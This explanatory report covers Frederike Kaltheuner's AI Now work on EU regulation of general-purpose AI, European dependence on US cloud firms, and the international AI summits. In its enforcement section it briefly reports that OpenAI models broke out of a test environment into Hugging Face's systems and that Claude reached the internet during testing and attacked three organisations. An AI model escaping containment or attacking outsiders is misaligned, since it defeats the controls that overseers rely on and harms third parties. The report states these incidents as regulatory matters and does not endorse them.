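# Frederike Kaltheuner's work at the AI Now Institute on general-purpose AI, market concentration and global governance

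## Kaltheuner's role at AI Now and the case for regulating the developers of general-purpose AI

Frederike Kaltheuner is a European technology policy analyst who works on AI, competition and human rights. Since 2024 she has worked with the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, first as its lead on Europe and global governance and later as an adviser. There she works on the concentration of power in the technology industry and what European governments can do about it. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the leading AI models and own the data centres that run them.

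Her background is in advocacy. She was a programme director at the campaign group Privacy International and then a Mozilla Fellow in 2019 and 2020, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Frederike Kaltheuner*. She became the founding director of the European AI and Society Fund and the first director of the Technology and Rights Division at Human Rights Watch, advised a vice-president of the European Commission, and edited *Fake AI* (2021), a book about AI and hype. On 20 March 2024, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Team Updates* announced that she would join "in the coming months" as Senior EU and Global Governance Lead, alongside Leevi Saari, a fellow on EU policy. The institute had published a piece by her and Saari by 1 July, so she most likely started that spring or early summer. She still held the post when she spoke at the Berlin technology conference re:publica in 2025, according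 to re:publica's *Frederike Kaltheuner*. A year later, re:publica listed her as a Senior Advisor to AI Now on industrial policy and competition, and as the founder of new possible, a consultancy whose clients include governments, foundations and companies.

Kate Crawford, an AI scholar, and Meredith Whittaker, now president of the messaging app Signal, co-founded AI Now, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are its co-executive directors.

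The industry they study has three layers. The bottom layer is compute, the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers use compute for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the model to answer users' requests. Much of it belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers. The middle layer is the models. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many products; the term comes from EU law and overlaps with "foundation model". Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, while a proprietary model is available only through its maker or the maker's chosen cloud partners. The top layer is applications, the products for end users that "downstream"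 firms build on developers' existing models.

AI industrial policy is the use of public funding, procurement and regulation by governments to build up a domestic AI industry. One common aim is AI sovereignty, roughly the ability to use and shape AI without others being able to cut off access or dictate terms, though people disagree about what exactly that takes. Commoditisation happens when models become interchangeable and compete on price. Developer-level regulation puts legal duties on the company that builds a model, as well as on those who put it to a particular use. The main dispute over general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act was whether Europe should regulate developers in this way.

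### A law built around intended use

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law, in which the obligations on a system depended on its use. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that a tool that screens job applicants would face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not. This approach works for products with a single purpose, because the manufacturer can assess the risks of that purpose. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* attributes the difficulty to models that firms can adapt to an almost infinite range of purposes. The same language model can write a poem, summarise a medical file and rank job applications, so it has no single intended use.

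Kak, West, Hanna and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that under the draft, a model with no predetermined use could not count as high-risk, so its developer escaped most of the documentation and accountability duties. Those duties fell instead on whoever turned the model into a high-risk product.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, tried to close the gap. By late 2022 it had agreed that the original developers should have some duties, left the Commission to work out which, and exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their documentation. The European Parliament was still settling its position when AI Now and its allies published their policy brief in April 2023.

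### The April 2023 brief

Kaltheuner did not write this brief. Kak and West led it with Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla and the researchers Zeerak Talat and Mehtab Khan, according to the AI Now Institute. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* lists 57 institutional and individual signatories, and neither Kaltheuner nor Human Rights Watch is among them. A search found no statements of her own on generative AI from her time at Human Rights Watch. The organisation interviewed her colleague Anna Bacciarelli for its explainer *Pandora's Box* (2023), published a few weeks after the brief. The brief is therefore good evidence of what the institute thought a year before Kaltheuner joined it, but only weak evidence of her own views.

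The argument starts with the definition of "general-purpose AI", which Kak and colleagues wanted to cover far more than chatbots. They worried that lawmakers would write rules for the kind of AI that was popular that spring, and they endorsed the Council's broad wording, which included image and speech recognition. West told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that discussion of the brief had begun before ChatGPT came out, and that the category included services such as Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition product. The brief adds more routine examples, such as statistical models that cloud companies rent out, which a hospital might use to predict health risks or a government might use to allocate welfare.

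The next argument is that some harms come from the model itself, whatever anyone builds on it. Models had produced hate speech against minorities, and had memorised and repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. These tendencies persist when a model is adapted to a new task, and nobody can check every use because nobody can list them all in advance. Kak and colleagues concluded that firms at the application layer cannot effectively mitigate these risks. This seems right for memorised data, since a downstream firm can filter the model's output but cannot remove the data from its parameters. The conclusion is too strong for bias. A firm that uses a model for one task can test how it treats different groups in that task, and may be better placed to do so than the developer.

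The brief's central demand is that regulators should follow the whole product cycle, including how developers collect, clean and label data and how they test the model. Khan gave Hendrix the example of a model that imitates musicians without paying them, where a regulator would have to examine the developer's data sources and licences. West argued that if only the last firm in the chain answers for the product, every firm further up has a kind of plausible deniability. The brief also notes that many downstream products still depend on the developer's cloud after launch, a theme AI Now developed in its October 2024 report on European industrial policy.

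The brief mentions résumé screening as a high-risk use, which makes it a good test of the argument. Suppose a start-up licenses a proprietary model, adapts it to rank job applications and sells the tool to employers. The tool keeps ranking women below men with the same experience. An employer can notice the pattern, put a person back in charge of the shortlist, or drop the tool. The start-up can also strip names from the applications, fine-tune the model (train it further) on better examples, or compare the scores of matched pairs of applicants. But it cannot inspect the training data to see where the pattern comes from, and it may not know which tests the developer skipped. If the developer swaps in a new version next month, the start-up has to begin again. Only the developer can change the original data or retrain the model from scratch, but it knows nothing about the vacancy or the applicants.

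Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission and has since become one of its critics, told Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that cases like Amazon's 2017 hiring scandal gave sound reasons to class hiring tools as high-risk. But Amazon had built its own tool, so it controlled the data, the model and how the tool was used, and could be held responsible for all three. In the start-up's case, different firms control these, so duties at only one level will leave part of the problem with a firm that cannot fix it.

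The Council's escape clause would have made that split worse. A developer could avoid its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. One sentence in the documentation, such as "not for employment decisions", would leave the start-up with the whole liability, including for choices about data that it never saw. Kak and colleagues compared this with online privacy notices, which users click through without learning anything. They wrote that downstream firms should answer for the context in which they apply a model, but objected to making those firms "wholly liable" for someone else's design.

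The brief's last point is about testing. A facial recognition system can score well on a standard dataset and still do much worse on racial minorities, and there were few agreed measures of any kind for language models. If the law had named particular benchmarks, developers could have passed them and looked no further, which the brief calls a "superficial checkbox exercise". It called for broad scrutiny and a say for civil society and independent researchers in setting the standards. This is sensible, but the brief does not address the uncertainty it creates for companies, which cannot know whether they comply if they do not know which tests count. The Act's critics complain about that sort of uncertainty most.

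### Start-ups, open models and haste

Mazzini complained to Spence that large corporations with big legal departments can cope with the Act, while compliance costs "could be prohibitive" for start-ups. His example is a smaller firm that makes hiring software. But such a firm builds on other companies' models, and its burden comes from the rules on high-risk uses. Duties on the developers of those models should help it somewhat. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made this case in *AI Act Trilogues* (2023). It argued that the builders of general-purpose systems have the money and knowledge to comply, and that a clear division of duties gives small European firms the information they need about the systems inside their products. It also expected those firms to find it easier to switch to European suppliers later. The argument is weaker for European companies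 that train their own models, since they have to meet the developers' duties with smaller budgets than their American rivals.

Open models were a gap in AI Now's brief. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that the brief does not treat open-source AI separately, even though Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the main host of open models, signed it. The argument about profit without responsibility hardly applies to a volunteer group that publishes a model, because the group earns nothing from the model's downstream uses. Lawmakers later addressed this by giving open-source developers lighter duties.

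In TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*, Mazzini also objected that the drafting was hurried and careless, under political pressure and a tight parliamentary calendar. "Without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI) would never have existed," he said. In September 2025 he told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that the EU should halt the Act and write a better law, if it needs one at all. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, shares much of the criticism but sees little use in a pause, because it would delay a flawed law without improving it.

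Uuk disputes the history. The Future of Life Institute and others had warned about general-purpose models in August 2021, and the Slovenian and French presidencies of the Council worked on the question before ChatGPT existed. Uuk has a stake in the answer, since he runs European policy at that institute and helped shape these provisions, but the dates support him, and West's account of the brief is consistent with them. The dates show that the problem was foreseen, but not that the final text was careful, and on that point the account of the man who drafted it is hard to dismiss. The stricter tier for the most powerful models was indeed added late, in 2023. The TVBS report also quotes the legal scholar Ho Chih-hsing, who asks why a threshold based on training compute should cover GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5.

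### What the Act requires and how Brussels enforces it

Parliament and Council reached agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. Providers, the Act's term for companies that put a GPAI model on the market, must now keep technical documentation, give downstream firms the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless their model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

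The Act as adopted in 2024 meets the brief's main demand, because developers have duties of their own that they cannot disclaim, but it only partly meets the rest. A trace of the old clause survives elsewhere in the Act. The maker of an AI system who clearly rules out its conversion into a high-risk one need not give documentation to a firm that converts it anyway. The definition is also narrower than Kak and colleagues wanted. It requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, so it would probably exclude a facial recognition service. For ordinary models, the duties are mostly about disclosure. In the hiring case, the start-up now has a right to information about the model, but the general list of duties does not oblige the developer to correct the bias.

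On testing, lawmakers did roughly what the brief advised. They kept benchmarks out of the Act and left the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Box-ticking remains a risk. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Kaltheuner raised a similar worry in 2026, that Europe could not audit or shape models made elsewhere.

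The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI providers, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes to it or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office employs more than 125 people, but Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36.

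The start-up with the hiring tool could itself report a developer that withheld the required information, using the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The start-up would have to give its name to the Commission, which promises confidentiality. A small firm that depends on one supplier may still hesitate to complain.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents were a harder test for the Office. The Commission questioned both companies in October. Bloomberg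 reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, while a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat them as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have doubts. Kak and colleagues had asked for oversight of the entire product cycle, including development and testing. If the exemption covers these incidents, the law leaves out a stage at which models have already done damage to outsiders.

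Meanwhile, the EU has amended the Act in the name of simplification. The Commission proposed the changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. They leave the GPAI duties and their enforcement date unchanged. They also strengthen the AI Office, which now has sole oversight of AI systems built on GPAI models where one company makes both, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. But they postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This temporarily reverses the approach of the 2021 draft, which burdened the start-up and spared the developer. For sixteen months, the developer of the model will answer to the AI Office, while the firm that sells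 the ranking tool will have no high-risk duties under the Act, though data protection and equality law will still bind it.

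## Why European spending on AI can deepen dependence on US firms

The AI Act puts duties on the companies that build models, but it does not determine who owns the models and the data centres. European governments hope to change that ownership through spending. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, proposed that Europe raise public and private investment by €800 billion a year, and counted its lack of hyperscalers among its weaknesses. A month later, the AI Now Institute published *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection of essays and interviews on who would benefit from the AI share of such spending. Kaltheuner, Saari, Kak and West wrote the opening chapter, and outside authors contributed the other eleven.

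### A market built around a few firms

When it announced this work, the AI Now Institute called concentration in the tech industry "constitutive of the AI market as we know it today". On this view, a few well-funded European start-ups could not fix the lack of competition. Training a large model takes compute, data, capital and skilled staff, and selling it takes a way to reach customers. The same companies control most of these resources, so a newcomer has to rent from them, sell through them, or both.

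Kaltheuner and her co-authors looked at a sample of prominent European AI companies, which had raised money from more varied sources than their American rivals, including local billionaires, national development banks and industrial groups. Some also spread their computing over several smaller providers. But companies that wanted customers worldwide ended up working with the hyperscalers. France's Mistral formed a partnership with Microsoft, and Finland's Silo AI offered its models on Google Cloud. "This flicker of diversity vanishes as scale increases," they wrote in the AI Now Institute collection. The sample leans towards companies with global ambitions, so it probably overstates how many end up working with the hyperscalers. The description "constitutive" also holds only if AI stays large and expensive, and they note that free open models were already undercutting companies that charged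 for theirs.

AI Now wanted the EU to decide which public interest its AI spending serves, and to check whether AI brings large productivity gains. It argued that public money should not strengthen companies that already dominate the market, and that companies receiving subsidies, land, water or energy should accept conditions on accountability, climate and labour, which trade unions and affected communities would help to write. Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk argue in their chapter that the EU Chips Act gave out subsidies without social or environmental conditions and shut the public out of the negotiations. AI Now also warned that the growth of large-scale AI may be incompatible with Europe's climate goals, and opposed blanket adoption of AI in public services, where automated systems had already harmed people on welfare. It wanted stronger enforcement of competition and data protection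 law alongside the spending.

Some of these aims conflict. If Europe limits data centres to protect the climate while its companies keep adopting AI, they will run more of it on servers elsewhere. AI Now's answer is to have less large-scale AI, and it asked whether Europe should invest in it at all. The recommendations leave governments that have already decided to invest with the hard problem of judging how strict their conditions can be before investors pull out.

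### Lovable and its suppliers

In June 2026 Kaltheuner and Saari applied the argument to individual companies in a series for the website Tech Policy Press. The introduction, *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026), criticised the assumption, which they see behind EU policy, that what is good for European AI companies and their investors is good for Europe. Their first case was Lovable, a Stockholm start-up that lets people build a website or app by describing it to a chatbot. By that June it had raised $540 million, at a valuation of $6.6 billion.

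Lovable sends its users' prompts to models from Anthropic and Google rather than to frontier models of its own. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) published their study, *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, just after the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, but they were concerned with dependence that develops more slowly.

One danger is that the supplier becomes a competitor. In April 2026, images on X appeared to show an app builder inside Anthropic's own chatbot, which would do much the same job as Lovable. Weeks later Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with legal start-ups that build on Claude. Kaltheuner and Saari compare such start-ups to an outsourced research department, because they pay to find out which products people want and the supplier can then copy the successful ones or buy the company.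 The images are weak evidence, since they suggest only that Anthropic could enter Lovable's market and don't show that Lovable lost any customers.

Lovable also has little control over what it buys. Anthropic had recently moved from a flat rate to charging by use, which disrupted the finances of companies that build on its models. A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without notice, as with the start-up that had the hiring tool.

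US firms can also earn money from Lovable, which pays for the models and computing behind its users' requests. On 4 June it announced a deal with Google Cloud that should increase its use of that cloud fivefold. CapitalG, Google's growth fund, led Lovable's latest funding round, and Google is also a large investor in the model maker Anthropic. Google can therefore earn from Lovable by selling it computing and models, and through its stakes in Anthropic and Lovable itself. Venture investors also want to sell their stakes at some point, and the richest buyers are American.

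Kaltheuner and Saari write that these costs take a "substantial share" of revenue at application companies, but they give no figure. The size of the share matters because a start-up that pays a fifth of its revenue to suppliers keeps most of the value, while one that pays four-fifths is closer to a reseller.

### Can start-ups protect themselves?

Defenders of the application layer point to proprietary data. Hospital groups and machine builders have records that American labs cannot download, which gives start-ups that work with them a defensible advantage. Kaltheuner and Saari reply that a general tool like Lovable has no such data and competes on speed and ease of use. That is fair for Lovable, but they are too quick to call these industrial data reserves "mythical". Their second case, the translation company DeepL, outperformed Google Translate in accuracy assessments by relying on high-quality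 data.

A start-up can also switch between models, and software from companies such as Germany's Langdock makes this easier. Kaltheuner and Saari object that a start-up that wants the best results must tune its product to one model, and that prices are low only because suppliers are still competing for market share. The point about prices is a forecast that depends on the labs ceasing to compete. As long as several of them sell similar models, customers who can switch limit what each lab can charge.

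Kaltheuner and Saari take open-weight models most seriously. If these match proprietary ones, a start-up can host its own copy and stop paying Anthropic or Google for access. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai describes open weights as the cheapest sovereignty tool and adds that most come from China. Kaltheuner and Saari answer that a handful of labs release the largest open models and may stop, and that a few companies still control the chips needed to run them. In the newsletter version, EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor's *The Limits of Building European AI on Borrowed Models*, they concede that open weights improve a start-up's bargaining position. They could concede more, because nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. The company risks losing access only to later versions. The best open models trail the best proprietary ones by some months, which is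 acceptable for many products.

Others accept the dependence and say Europe should profit from applications, as Booking.com and Netflix did in the internet era. SAP's chief executive made a similar case in *The Economist* in 2025. Kaltheuner and Saari respond with the example of Spotify, which runs on another company's cloud, passes most of its revenue to rights holders and has fought Apple for years over App Store fees. Spotify is also one of Europe's most successful technology companies, so its example supports their claim that commercial success does not bring independence, but does not show that applications are a bad business for Europe.

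### Why DeepL went to Amazon

Unlike Lovable, the Cologne company DeepL trains its own proprietary models, which it does in Sweden. It attracted privacy-conscious customers by promising to process their data on its own servers in Germany and Iceland. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it was partnering with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and would no longer process data only on its own servers. Many people saw this as a betrayal of Europe.

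In *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) attribute DeepL's use of AWS to commercial pressures. DeepL's multinational customers want the same service everywhere, and the company is moving into live voice translation, where delays spoil a conversation. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel by cable from Singapore to southern Sweden and back, before any processing time is added. AWS already has data centres around the world, whereas DeepL would have had to take on debt to build its own, shortly before a planned stock market listing. AWS also runs a marketplace where companies can buy DeepL through their existing Amazon account, which helps DeepL compete with a rival as widespread as Google Translate.

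This reconstruction is plausible but mostly inference, and Kaltheuner and Saari hedge parts of it with "likely". They claim much more firmly that no European provider could have met DeepL's needs, but they show no comparison of offers. DeepL also depends less on Amazon than Lovable does on its suppliers, because DeepL owns its models and could in principle move them.

### Why European clouds seldom run the largest models

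Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 65–70% of the European cloud infrastructure market, according to figures cited by the Oxford Internet Institute. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that AI strengthens that position because the leading proprietary models come bundled with these clouds. Anthropic has ties to Google and Amazon, OpenAI has ties to Microsoft and Amazon, and Google sells its own Gemini. The labs get capital and cheaper computing, and the cloud companies get models that European clouds cannot offer. Even SAP's "sovereign" service, OpenAI for Germany, runs on Microsoft's cloud.

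That leaves European clouds with open-weight models, and the largest of these are expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory, so storing a single copy requires 14 chips with 200 gigabytes each. The provider has to reserve those chips for the model and pay for them even if no customers use it.

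The risk of idle servers deters newcomers more than hyperscalers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a server costs €40 an hour and earns €100 an hour at full load, so it breaks even at 40% use. A newcomer that finds customers for only 20% of its capacity earns €20 an hour per server, which leaves a loss of €20. A hyperscaler with the same customer demand can use the other 80% for internal work, such as training its own models. If that work is worth €32 an hour, the hyperscaler gets €52 in total value and comes out €12 ahead. It would break even if the internal work were worth only €20.

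The newcomer could also sell its idle 80% in bulk for €32 and make the same €12. But the customers who need that much computing are mostly large American technology companies. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) examined 19 European AI cloud providers and found this pattern. Many of the largest specialist providers, or neoclouds, serve as "overflow capacity" for the hyperscalers they were meant to challenge.

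Most European cloud providers choose smaller or older models. This gives customers less reason to use them, which makes it harder for the providers to justify buying more chips. In June 2026 the largest model at Germany's IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which had last led the field in mid-2024. France's Scaleway was furthest ahead, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025. Kaltheuner and Saari warned that the providers' model catalogues change quickly.

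Two companies are too few to show how common this is. Both sell worldwide, where the incentive to rely on hyperscalers is strongest, and a firm that makes inspection software for German factories may never have that incentive. The studies also trace commercial choices rather than the effects of public money, so they show how dependence arises but not whether European spending has increased it.

Saari and Wu give a closer example, a data centre that Apto is building near Milan for a hyperscaler, with money from the European Investment Bank. They also coined the term "handover blindness", which Kaltheuner later used with Saari. It describes a policy that pays to train models on European public supercomputers but overlooks that companies may then move those models to American clouds for inference, where much of the money is.

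### The gigafactories and the cloud law

The AI Gigafactories, very large data centres that the EU planned mainly for training frontier models, are the biggest test of the argument. The tender for up to seven of them opened on 30 July 2026, with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips in each of four and at least 100,000 in each of the other three, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The headline figure is €30 billion, but the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match.

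The public money comes as advance orders for computing time. Zuzanna Warso, who also contributed to AI Now's 2024 collection, sets out the terms in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's orders can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. If member states match that, public orders cover about a third, and the operator must find other customers to recover the rest. The tender allows hyperscalers to be those customers, and the services they run there may fall outside the site's general sovereignty conditions. Kaltheuner and Saari had warned in June that Europe risked subsidising computing capacity for the leading American labs.

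The tender contains safeguards. A company under EU control must coordinate each site, core technical work must stay in the EU, and bidders need a plan for European-controlled software by the fourth year. The tender also sets standards for energy and water efficiency. These requirements partly meet the conditions AI Now wanted in 2024.

Handover blindness may be less of a problem than Kaltheuner and Saari feared. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other companies plan a joint bid for sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, and that two of the partners would bring platforms for running models as well as training them. However, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) doubts that remote sites are suitable for running models, because users need quick responses from nearby.

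American chipmakers will probably benefit in either case. In November the EU tightened the chip requirements, which pushes bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Saari and Wu had advised governments to do the opposite and save money by buying chips slightly behind the newest generation.

The Commission moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, Economía Digital reported in *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away. On 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for the four smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to commit funds. Bids for the three large sites were still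 due on 3 December.

The bigger doubt is whether there will be enough demand. Mistral, the obvious European customer, is building its own data centres in Sweden and near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied to critics that the aim is "sovereign compute", where European law fully protects the data. That meets a real need, but it is still unclear who will pay for the remaining capacity.

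The Apply AI Strategy aims to increase demand instead, by encouraging companies and public bodies to adopt AI. Kaltheuner and Saari object that most demand is for proprietary models, so more adoption means more business for the hyperscalers. The Commission's supporting report counts over 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, together worth €161 billion, but it sorts them by headquarters and does not track their spending on suppliers. However, a factory that spends €1 on an American model and saves €10 is better off, even though it is more dependent. Before the money was paid out, AI Now wanted to know whether such savings are typical.

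The Commission proposed the third measure, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), in June 2026. It aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity and steer a small part of public-sector demand to European providers. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, it would also grade cloud and AI systems on four levels of sovereignty, so that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. Its final terms depend on negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states.

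Kaltheuner and Saari criticize CADA for treating cloud computing as one generic product. Germany's Hetzner rents out servers cheaply but offers no ready-made AI service, while Scaleway offers one but lacks global reach. More and more customers also want a particular proprietary model that neither company can sell them. New data-centre capacity may therefore go to the same tenants as before. In its impact assessment, which Warso cites, the Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for around 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028.

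European cloud companies want the law to go further. In March, 25 of their chief executives called for rules on ownership and "effective control", according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). Meyers (2026), in *Europe’s tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, would instead judge success by whether Europe makes technologies that the rest of the world cannot do without. Kaltheuner and her co-authors named one such technology in 2024, the lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that chipmakers need for leading-edge chips. They considered it almost the only leverage of that kind Europe has in AI hardware.

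## Responses to the international AI summits

European law and funding have limited influence because most of the leading AI companies are based outside Europe. Since 2023, governments have also met those companies at international summits, which produce declarations and voluntary commitments that nobody can enforce. AI Now has criticised the summits from the start, mostly through Kak and West. Kaltheuner's own contribution dates from the weeks around the Paris summit of February 2025.

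### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-nine governments signed a declaration promising to work together on safe AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. China signed alongside the United States and the EU, though *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that they agreed on very little else at the time. AI companies also made commitments on testing models before release.

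Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI safety researcher, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that supporters of the summits wanted a shared scientific account of the risks from frontier models, a place for companies to present their safety plans, and some cooperation between rival powers. They got part of this. A panel of experts began work on an International AI Safety Report and presented an interim version at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where more companies brought safety frameworks. A common report is useful even without a treaty, because governments that distrust each other can at least argue from the same evidence.

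Kak was one of three civil society representatives at the Bletchley table, according to the AI Now Institute. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she told ministers and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". She said the participants were treating ever larger models as inevitable. A few companies control the resources that larger models need, so a safety policy that assumes models will keep growing also assumes those companies will keep their position.

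She welcomed independent testing before release, but thought that the companies' agreement to it would stay fragile until lawmakers made testing compulsory. A company has little reason to change a product when a test result threatens its profits, and testers may lack the money, access or legal protection to be independent. Kak wanted developers to show that they had dealt with a model's risks before releasing it widely. She also asked "safety for whom", because laboratory tests can miss harm that a system causes in use, such as helping to deny an elderly patient health cover.

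Kaltheuner had not yet joined AI Now at the time of the speech, so it is background to her views. She is not known to have commented on the Seoul summit, which took place around the time she joined.

### What DeepSeek did and did not change

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed well and reportedly took far less compute to train than rival models. The news reduced the stock market's value by about a trillion dollars, according to Bruegel. Some officials in Brussels concluded that Europe could compete after all. Kaltheuner and Saari disagreed in the EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor's *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0*, which appeared on 30 January, eleven days before the Paris summit opened.

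Their main point was that although DeepSeek had made training cheaper, running a model for millions of users would still take a great deal of compute. Suppose a developer spends €100 million to train a model and €10 million a month to run it. If a new method cuts the training cost by 90%, the developer saves €90 million once but still pays €120 million a year to run the model, mostly to whoever owns the data centres. If the cheaper model attracts more users, that bill rises. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had welcomed the prospect of AI as a commodity "that we cannot get enough of".

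Commoditisation would also favour companies that already have customers. Google and Microsoft can add a model to products that millions of people already use, while a European developer has to win customers one contract at a time. European companies would still need American chips, and the outgoing Biden administration had just announced export controls that covered several EU countries, including Poland. The EU had committed €1.5 billion to computing capacity for training, which Kaltheuner and Saari called a drop in the ocean compared with the hyperscalers' spending. IPS Journal's *Europe between DeepSeek and Trump*, which draws on the newsletter, describes the race as "rigged from the start".

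Kaltheuner and Saari were more cautious about model developers. They thought it too early to say whether companies with closed models would lose their advantage, and noted that good open models could reduce Mistral's margins too. Others saw DeepSeek as a reason to doubt the idea of market concentration altogether. The International Center for Law & Economics' *DeepSeek Shows Why Regulators May Be Getting AI Wrong* contrasted DeepSeek with more than a year of warnings from competition authorities that a handful of firms would dominate AI. Bruegel expected price competition between models to make investment in very large data centres riskier, which counts against the view that the owners of those data centres are bound to profit.

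Both sides have been partly right. Open-weight models have made the market for models more open than the warnings implied, but the hyperscalers still dominate the European cloud market. The argument about inference could still fail if the cost per request falls faster than the number of requests grows, because total spending on cloud computing would then shrink.

In the newsletter, Kaltheuner and Saari also asked whether Europe should join an AI race at all. They thought the word "race" implied that the winner takes everything and that there is no time to think. As in AI Now's 2024 collection, they wanted the EU to decide first what role AI should play in Europe. They added that DeepSeek had shown the belief in bigger models to be a speculative bet. This point is weaker now that Chinese developers have themselves built much larger models, such as Kimi K3. But the argument about ownership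 doesn't depend on the bet failing, and it is stronger if scale matters.

### Paris turns from safety to investment

France renamed its event the AI Action Summit and put much more emphasis on innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with €200 billion for Europe. Of that, €50 billion came from EU programmes that were already law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Private Investors Are Steering Europe’s AI Race*. The other €150 billion was a five-year pledge by investors led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, according to RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025).

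Kaltheuner and Saari had warned against this kind of announcement. In the January issue they criticised Europe's reaction to Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that Donald Trump had announced that month. The money was private, the backers had not yet secured all of it, and the event let Trump take credit for the investment while making the AI industry look too important to restrain. They told Europeans "not to fall for cheap PR". Most of von der Leyen's figure also came from private pledges, although it included real public money.

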